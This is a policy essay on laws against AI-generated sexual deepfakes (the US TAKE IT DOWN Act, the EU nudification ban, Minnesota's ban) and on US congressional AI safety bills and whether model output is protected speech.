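The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Later in January, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. Britain's privacy regulator and California's attorney general also opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, by temporarily blocking Grok. This stopped people there from getting new images from the chatbot, but it also prevented them from using it lawfully.

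### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

American federal law already made it a crime to publish some of these images, but platforms did not yet have to remove them on request. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, applies to anyone who knowingly publishes, or threatens to publish, an intimate photograph or deepfake of an identifiable person without consent. Publishing an image of an adult is a crime only if the publisher intended or caused harm and the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor.

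It is unclear how many of Grok's images this covers. The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a guide for victims, counts a picture of someone in underwear as intimate. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that people typically take "intimate" to mean nude. The statute's definition supports this narrower reading, since it refers to uncovered body parts and sexual acts. On that reading, many of the bikini pictures would fall outside the Act, even if they were degrading.

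The removal duty began on 19 May 2026. A victim, or someone acting for the victim, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that its publication was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find known identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much effort this requires.

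The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally polices unfair business practices, enforces the duty. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the agency sent reminders to at least 15 companies, including X, before the deadline. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also asked platforms to number each removal request, a step the statute doesn't mention, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

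On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools remove the clothes from people in photographs. The letters show that a removal duty can do little about the tools themselves. The FTC objected that the companies gave victims no way to request removal, so a company could in principle satisfy the letter by adding a complaint form while still offering the tool. The FTC told the companies that the letters were not formal findings of a violation. Federal prosecutors in New York have announced two arrests under the Act. The FTC seems not to have sued any platform over the removal duty by early December.

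### Notices that nobody can contest

The Act does not require a platform to notify the person who posted an image that someone has complained, or to let that person reply. It has no specific penalty for a false request. It also protects platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. American copyright law, which has a similar removal system, lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice and allows claims against people who knowingly misrepresent material as infringing.

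Suppose an adult performer publishes a sexual video of herself, and a stalker signs a removal request in her name. A moderator can't tell from the video whether she agreed to publish it. The cautious choice is to remove it, as it is under India's three-hour deadline, although 48 hours at least gives the platform time to contact her.

Journalism is also at risk, because the exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the removal duty. A politician could request the removal of a newspaper's photograph of a naked protester or evidence of sexual misconduct by representing the person shown or falsely claiming to. President Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The danger to ordinary political criticism is smaller, since a moderator who looks at a clothed politician or a written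 post can easily see that the Act doesn't apply, but software that removes whatever people report would not make that check.

There seem to be no public figures on how often people misuse the removal process. The complaint site that the FTC (2026) opened in May invites reports of platforms that fail to remove images or have no removal process, so it would not reveal lawful images that were wrongly taken down. The FTC could require large platforms to publish how many requests they receive, reject and later reverse, without naming any victim.

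### Europe's ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from supplying AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies even before anyone has used a system to make such material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces this wording and a separate ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI content.

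The ban covers more than specialised "nudify" apps. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the rule in either of two cases:

- The provider intends the system to make the prohibited material.
- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The safeguards can include removing such images from the training data, training the model to refuse, checking requests and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also consider foreseeable attempts to get round them without significant technical changes, and respond if people succeed. A careful company is therefore not necessarily in breach if a determined user gets round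 its safeguards once. A developer may still build a model that is technically able to produce nudity.

A user breaks the ban only by using an AI system in order to make prohibited material. Producing such material by accident doesn't break the ban, and neither does lawfully using a system whose provider neglected the safeguards.

Several limits on the ban protect lawful expression. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, unidentifiable people, medical images, or nude images made with consent. It also does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts stay hidden. This last exclusion applies to many of the bikini images that Grok made, so the ban would have stopped only part of what caused the public outcry.

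There is no general exemption for satire. A realistic nude image of a prime minister as the emperor with no clothes would be illegal to make without consent, even with a prominent label, but a cartoon of the same scene would be lawful. This restricts political humour, but the restriction is fairly small because the artist can make the same point with a drawing or by covering the nudity.

The consent rule requires a company that offers a tool for making intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. This protects victims, but stolen consent records could expose everyone who used the tool lawfully. Data protection law requires these companies to limit and secure the data they keep.

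### How the ban entered the AI Act

The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament adopted an equivalent at the same time, according to Cuatrecasas. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who helped design the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that tackling the technology was better than reprimanding platforms.

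European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, accepts that the harm is real but criticises the procedure. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that legislators rushed the ban through a law meant to simplify the AI Act, although the Act already had a process for reviewing prohibited practices. Because of the rush, companies must decide what counts as an adequate safeguard before they have the final guidance. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect.

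National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement of the AI Act. For AI built into a very large platform, as Grok is on X, the Commission starts with the risk assessment the platform must make under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Office can still investigate the AI system itself. European regulators can therefore examine both the tool and the spread of its images, which Ofcom could not do. To limit this combined power, the law requires the company's consent before regulators use information gathered under one act to enforce the other.

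On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Questioning app stores makes sense because they can remove an app even if its anonymous developer outside Europe ignores a fine.

### Minnesota's broader ban

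Minnesota passed a similar ban and is now defending it in court. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and prohibits companies from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person with an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The bill passed the state senate unanimously, and only one house member opposed it.

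xAI sued in late July. Its complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Request by Elon Musk's xAI to temporarily halt Minnesota nudification technology ban*, argues that the law also bans images that are consensual, non-sexual or never shared. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law, condemns the apps but largely agrees with the company. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, calls the law badly drafted and "ridiculously overbroad". Minnesota answers that it acted against a staggering amount of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok.

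A federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the company was likely to win its free speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law anyway. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, as CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports, so other states can't tell which part needs changing.

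The European wording addresses xAI's main objections better because it includes an exception for consent and requires reasonable safeguards, but it would still restrict images that users never share. An American state could copy both features, but xAI or another developer could still argue that a private image harms nobody and that banning publication would be enough.

| | TAKE IT DOWN removal duty | EU ban | Minnesota ban (suspended) |
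|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A request about a published image | What a system can foreseeably make, or a user's purpose | A tool that lets users make the image |
| Who must act | Platforms | Providers and people who use AI for this purpose | Companies that offer the tool |
| Does it cover real, unaltered photographs? | Yes | No | No |
| Does consent make the image lawful? | Yes | Yes | No, according to xAI |

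### Why agreement is wide, and where it ends

Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act with only two votes against it in the House. Such agreement is much rarer for laws on misinformation. A sexual deepfake has an identifiable victim who can say whether she consented, while nobody can speak that way for "civic discourse". Officials also don't need to decide whether the image is true, because a fake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. A ban on such images restricts public debate very little, since people can criticise a politician without making sexual images of her.

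These reasons don't justify a rule where the person shown consented. There is then no victim, and removing the image or refusing to generate it suppresses lawful adult expression. A cautious developer may block all nudity, including the work of painters and sex educators, because that is easier than checking consent. The EU's exclusions make such a block unnecessary, but they don't require companies to allow all lawful content.

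The TAKE IT DOWN Act excludes email and broadband providers, but the FTC counts messaging services as covered platforms, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. A service with end-to-end encryption can't read its users' messages, so to look for copies of a reported image it would have to scan pictures on people's phones before they send them, or weaken the encryption. Both would expose the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. The Act's "reasonable efforts" standard probably doesn't require this, but Orrick advises companies to detect and block images proactively because the 48-hour removal deadline is short. Congress could settle the matter by stating that the Act doesn't require anyone to scan private messages.

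### Whether safeguards reduce the need for removal

Engadget calculated from the CCDH figures that Grok made an average of about 190 sexualised images a minute over the 11 days. At that rate, it would have posted almost 550,000 more during the 48 hours a platform has to deal with one complaint. Victims would also have had to find the images before they could complain. If a safeguard had stopped 95% of the 3 million images, about 150,000 would have remained, still a great many but far more manageable. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made the same case for the European ban in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, saying that removal after the harm is done is not enough.

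The 95% is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the period after X's January changes. The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* reports that xAI says its image tool now has "rigorous protections" and that the company has begun suing users it accuses of evading them. The lawsuits suggest that some people still evade the protections.

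Others can switch to a different tool. People had downloaded nudify apps 483 million times by April 2026, according to The Legal 500. A developer also can't recall an open model once people have copies. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the European ban to make abuse harder and to push large companies to think more about safeguards. That seems realistic, since much of the damage in January came from how easy Grok was to use and how quickly it published the results to a large audience.

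Removal duties would be necessary even if every AI developer had perfect safeguards, because a former partner can publish a real intimate photograph. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Congress could make the American removal process fairer without making it slower. A platform could take a reported image down within 48 hours, notify the poster, and restore the image if the poster showed that the people in it had consented or that the complainant was an impostor. Anyone who knowingly lied in a request could face a penalty. The image could stay down during the dispute, because a victim can't undo its circulation, whereas a consenting performer usually loses only a few days of availability. News photographs need a faster review, since they may lose most of their value in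 that time.

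## Broad and narrow AI bills in the United States Congress

Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act almost unanimously, but it has never passed a general law on AI safety. Its members disagree about how strict such a law should be and whether it should cover labels, platforms and political bias or only catastrophic risk.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered both powerful models and content. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order also required the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on watermarking and other ways of showing where content came from. Private speakers did not have to follow that guidance, so the order hardly burdened expression. The Republican Party nevertheless said in its 2024 platform that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI.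 Donald Trump repealed the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty too.

The charge that "safety" meant censorship then shaped American policy quite directly. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. The plan kept tests of whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also recommended that federal agencies buy language models only from developers that keep them free of ideological bias. Officials would therefore still judge what models say.

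American influence on Britain is less certain. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers said the aim was to focus on crime and national security. The change came three days after Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but the timing alone doesn't prove that American pressure caused it.

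### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

On 18 March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as 291 pages long and the most comprehensive federal AI bill so far. The draft incorporates many existing bills by senators of both parties, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. Blackburn told a hearing that Trump had asked her to write a starting point for discussion.

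Model safety requirements take up a small part of Senator Blackburn's discussion draft. Her office's March summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced systems for risks such as loss of control and use as weapons. Blackburn's December 2025 outline went further and would have required developers of frontier models to adopt catastrophic-risk protocols and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, according to National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). The March summary does not mention either duty.

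The rest of the draft affects speech much more:

- Chatbot developers would owe users a duty of care, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Injured people could sue developers, including for psychological anguish and damage to their reputation.
- NIST would write standards for provenance data, watermarks and detection. Companies whose AI tools generate creative or journalistic content would have to let its owners attach provenance data, and nobody could remove it.
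- People could sue anyone who distributes a digital replica of their voice or appearance without permission. A platform would be liable if it knew that the person had not agreed.
- Platforms would have to protect users under 17 from harms such as severe harassment, and chatbot companies would have to verify users' ages.
- Outside auditors would check "high-risk" AI systems every year for political bias.
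- Section 230 would end two years after the law passed.

### How a voluntary label becomes hard to refuse

The provenance part looks mild on its own, because NIST would write the standards and nothing in Blackburn's summary requires platforms to show viewers a label. Ending Section 230 would change that, as the example of the video of the mayor promising to close a hospital shows.

At present the mayor can sue the consultancy that made the video, but Section 230 lets the platform get the case against it dismissed early. Without Section 230, the mayor could sue the platform for defamation and would try to show that it knew, or should have known, that the video was fake. A watermark in the file would help, because the mayor's lawyer could argue that NIST had published a method for reading such marks and that a careful company would have used it. American courts often accept an industry standard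 as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even if the standard is voluntary. A platform that ignored the NIST standards would therefore take a legal risk with every realistic fake it hosted.

The right to one's likeness would add to the pressure. Once the mayor complained, the platform would know that the mayor had not agreed to the replica. A label would not help, because the claim concerns consent, not deception. The bill that Blackburn borrowed this part from has exceptions for news, satire and parody, but the platform would have to decide whether one applied while handling the complaint.

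Suppose, using invented figures, that defending a lawsuit costs a platform $50,000 even if it wins, and that one in 10,000 realistic political fakes leads to a lawsuit. Hosting each fake then costs the platform an average of $5, probably much more than it earns from advertising on a typical video. The First Amendment would not fully replace Section 230, because platforms would still have to pay to defend the many cases about lawful satire that they would win.

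It is harder to predict whether platforms would remove more content or monitor less of it. In 1991 a federal court found that CompuServe, an early online service that didn't review users' posts, was not liable for defamation it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court found that its competitor Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, in part so that companies would not become liable because they moderated. If Congress simply repealed the section, some platforms might avoid reading watermarks so that they could deny knowing about fakes. The draft's duties to protect children would make this difficult for large platforms, since they would have to monitor their services anyway. Platforms therefore seem more likely to remove doubtful content than to monitor less.

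The duty of care could have a similar effect on chatbots. A developer that might have to pay for damage to a politician's reputation has a reason to make its chatbot refuse questions about that politician, even questions about proven misconduct.

### What a political-bias audit would measure

Auditors could look for two different kinds of political bias. In the first kind, an AI hiring tool might reject applicants because they once worked for the Republican Party. An auditor can test for this by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for the party and comparing the results. The auditor doesn't have to decide which party is right, and a rule against this bias resembles existing laws against discrimination.

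A chatbot might also describe one party's politicians more favourably than the other's. The complaint in Blackburn's summary about "bias against conservative figures" suggests that the audits are meant to cover this too. An auditor would then need a standard of fairness for opinions. If a chatbot gives longer lists of false statements for one president than for another, the model may be biased or the presidents may have differed in honesty. To tell which, the auditor would have to judge how honest each president was, and under the draft that judgment would have legal consequences.

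How many chatbots this would affect depends on what counts as high-risk. In National Law Review's account of the December outline, the term generally means systems that affect health, safety, education, employment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. A chatbot for schools could qualify, while one for writing poems might not. National Law Review also asks who would conduct the audits and warns that successive administrations could use them as political weapons.

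A content audit of private chatbots would be hard to defend in court, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state may adjust private speech to achieve a better ideological balance. The audits would also conflict with the duty of care. If a developer made its chatbot avoid risky claims about politicians, the refusals would look partisan in a year when one party's politicians were involved in more lawsuits. The safest way for the developer to meet both requirements would be to keep the chatbot from discussing any living politician.

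The draft's rule on federal purchasing is legally safer, because a government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to regulate what others use. Agencies could buy only language models that meet "unbiased AI principles", which include historical accuracy and ideological neutrality, and a vendor that failed to meet them would pay for its system's removal. But a company that trains one model for all its customers might adjust everyone's answers to keep a federal contract.

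Two days after Blackburn's draft, the White House published its own legislative framework, asking Congress to stop federal agencies from coercing technology companies into changing content for partisan reasons. Mandatory audits of chatbots' opinions would be hard to reconcile with that request.

### Bills limited to catastrophic risk

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company showed privately to members of Congress in October 2026, is much narrower than Blackburn's. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The government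 could not block a persuasive chatbot or a realistic video generator just because it misled many voters.

Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

These limits follow a June framework in which Anthropic (2026) proposed several safeguards against abuse of power by officials. One would bar an agency from favouring or punishing a developer for reasons unrelated to the listed risks. This would protect, for example, a company whose chatbot had annoyed the president. It would also protect the business of Anthropic, which has been in such disputes itself.

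Safety advocates thought the draft protected developers too much. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also stop states from suspending models on their own. Calvin concluded that it would protect people less than existing law does. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He called the draft weaker than its main competitor but saw some sense in limiting emergency powers that a hostile president could easily misuse.

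That competitor began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft of June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It was broad, with parts on schools, jobs and cybersecurity, but cautious about regulating content. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would direct a federal centre to develop voluntary guidelines for detecting and labelling synthetic content. It would also raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI and for using AI to impersonate a federal official. These crimes already require deception for gain or a false claim of authority, so the changes would add little risk for satire.

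Their draft also called for a study of "jawboning", in which officials informally press companies to change what users see. The study would cover systems that generate answers as well as those that rank posts, and would recommend ways for people to obtain redress. No other federal AI proposal described here calls for measuring pressure from officials. However, the study itself would not stop officials from applying pressure, and the commerce secretary, who would conduct it, might be one of those officials.

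The draft would have affected labels most by barring states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said this would override parts of California's law on hidden marks. A title about frontier safety would thus have replaced some binding rules on marking with voluntary guidelines.

In July the sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on that version, lists the bill's main parts as transparency, audits, incident reports, emergency powers and limits on state law in three areas. None of these parts covers labels or platforms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage.

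Two stricter bills appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and describes no duties on labelling, platforms or political bias in any of the three.

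| Proposal | Who checks the model | Who can stop it | Content provisions | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Licensed private auditors | Courts can enforce the audit rules | Voluntary labelling guidelines, higher fraud penalties, jawboning study | Blocks rules on model development for three years |
| Anthropic draft (October) | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | None reported | Overrides some rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents |
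| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent private organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | None reported | Overrides only weaker rules |
| MONITOR Act | Independent private organisations | The new regulator, which must approve each release | None reported | Keeps stronger rules |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | The commerce secretary | None reported | Keeps stronger rules |

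A bill can still affect expression without mentioning content. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set safety standards and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Unless the final text limits these terms to listed physical harms, a secretary could argue that a model that spreads political falsehoods is dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, so a court might have to decide whether a false answer about somebody is such an action. Congress could easily fix both problems by defining the harm, as Anthropic's draft does.

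### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will take control of both chambers in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice.

The clearest change since then concerns state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties in the areas it covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep stronger ones. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill. A series of accidents involving AI agents had already increased support for regulation, so the elections were probably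 not the only cause of the change. But the elections made it less likely that Congress will cancel California's marking rules as part of a safety law.

Democrats still need Republican votes to pass most bills. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill that imposed a duty to fight misinformation would have little chance of winning those votes. Any bill that hasn't passed Congress by early January expires and must start again. That includes a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, which the Senate passed in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

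### Whether a model's output is protected speech

Even a bill that never mentions content could conflict with the First Amendment, because language models mainly produce words. If those words are protected speech, an order to block a model might be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone can hear it. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would endanger national security.

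The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that model output is nobody's speech in the constitutional sense. An AI system has no constitutional rights. Its developer does not speak through it either, because it can produce countless statements that the developer never thought of and may disagree with. Salib compares the system to a child, whose words are not the parents' expression. Users do not speak the answers to their questions, just as someone who asks a librarian for help does not speak the librarian's reply. Salib accepts that restricting AI can burden people who use it to learn and write. But he thinks this burden justifies only weaker protection, which would leave room for safety laws.

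Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They agree that the AI itself has no rights. In their view, developers may have some, because they choose how a model should respond, but the rights of users matter more. Americans have a right to receive information even when its source has no constitutional rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected people who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad, though the foreign governments that produced it had no First Amendment rights. Users also speak through AI, for example when they generate and publish a campaign leaflet.

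The disagreement about developers depends partly on how much control they have over a model's opinions. Salib's comparison fits a model that picks up its opinions by accident from a huge collection of text, but it fits less well when a company trains the model to follow values it has written down. This is a problem for supporters of political-bias audits, because the more convincingly they show that a developer deliberately gave its chatbot left-wing opinions, the more the chatbot's answers look like the developer's own expression, which the government is not allowed to correct. A bill about cyberattacks avoids this problem because no one has to argue that a developer deliberately gave its chatbot political opinions.

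Volokh and colleagues seem to have the better case on the rights of users. A law that forbade chatbots to criticise the president would harm readers whether or not chatbots count as speakers. This does not mean that every restriction on a model deserves the strictest test, because the government's reason for the restriction also matters.

### What the courts have decided

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.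 The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

Later courts have mostly avoided the question. Judge Mendez protected Christopher Kohls's AI-made parody of Kamala Harris, but Kohls had planned and published it himself, so there was clearly a human speaker. In xAI's case about training data, the judge ruled on the company's summaries, not its chatbot's answers. The appeals court that suspended Minnesota's ban on nudification tools gave no reasons. No American appeals court seems to have decided, with reasons, whether a chatbot's answer to its user is protected.

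Courts have ruled more often on software. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel found that requiring a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code was a prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted what the program did. A language model's weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument, so the comparison with a working program is fairly natural.

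Under that approach, rules on some of the risks listed in the narrow bills would be easier to challenge than rules on others. A rule against a model breaking into a power company's network, or copying itself to escape its developer, regulates conduct. Help with a biological weapon usually consists of information, so a rule against it depends on what the model says, though the government would still have a very strong reason for the rule. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, which suggests why a law should exclude material that is already public.

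The procedure for blocking a model also matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a board which licensed films had to act quickly, go to court itself to ban a film, and prove its case there. Anthropic's draft would come close to this, since only a judge could halt a model. The MONITOR Act is more open to challenge, because a model would stay off the market until a regulator approved it. If courts treated a model's output as speech, the act would probably need a short deadline for each decision and a quick appeal. According to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, Senate leaders were discussing a power to block models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. That would make the company start the case, which *Freedman* did not allow for films.

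The government has already blocked models without any such law. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued, and that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. The Commerce Department withdrew them at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A narrow statute could therefore protect expression better than no statute, because the government would have to act on stated grounds and involve a judge instead of improvising.

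The main argument against requiring a judge to approve a halt first is that a model already attacking hospitals could do great damage while lawyers prepare. Anthropic's framework suggests letting the government impose a temporary halt that ends automatically unless a court upholds it. This would largely solve the problem of delay, but it would not answer Calvin's objection that the conditions for halting a model are too strict.

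### One bill or several

A severability clause, which preserves the valid parts of a statute when a court strikes down others, only partly supports the legal case for a single bill. It could save the Energy Department's evaluations if a court struck down the political-bias audits. But it can't save a part that stops working without the others, and the parts of Blackburn's draft strengthen one another. If courts struck down the provision on likenesses, platforms would still face the repeal of Section 230 and would have lost their immunity under a compromise that no longer existed.

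Separate bills also have a legal weakness, because a safety bill that overrides state law can remove marking duties that its drafters never discussed, as the Great American AI Act nearly did. Keeping the subjects apart requires a provision on state law that is as narrow as the bill's safety duties.

A broad bill can bring together groups that agree on little else. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes support from the Authors Guild, which wants protection for writers, and from the conservative Article III Project, which wants an end to conflicting state laws. Neither group needed to mention loss of control in its statement. But breadth also attracts opponents. Technology companies object to liability, civil liberties groups to the loss of Section 230, and some progressives to limits on state law. The technology think tank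 ITIF rejected the draft on the day it appeared, in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point* (2026).

Congressional procedure makes this worse. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight committees. If each had an independent 80% chance of approving its part, the bill would have had a 17% chance of getting through all eight. Committees do not decide independently, and party leaders can bypass them, but the sponsors evidently saw the danger, because they divided the draft into 11 bills. Several cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte was considering recombining them for a single vote.

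A broad bill may also try to solve the problem by changing how companies are structured. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would bar licensed AI companies from running search engines or social media, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Under this rule, Musk could not have owned both Grok and X, and no official would have needed to judge individual images. But the plan would also break up Google and Meta and require AI companies to get permission from Congress to operate. Companies would have good reason not to offend the politicians they must ask to renew their charters every ten years.

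The practical benefits of a single bill come mostly from shared technical work. Companies need one definition of a developer, one place to send reports and one set of marking standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could provide all of these under several statutes, since it already tests models and both broad drafts would have it work on detecting synthetic content. Members of Congress increasingly agree on audits and incident reports, so Congress could pass a frontier safety law now and take up provenance and likeness rights later in separate bills. It might never get to those bills, but for labels that risk is tolerable as long as states remain free to act. The provision on state law is therefore at least as important as the number of bills.
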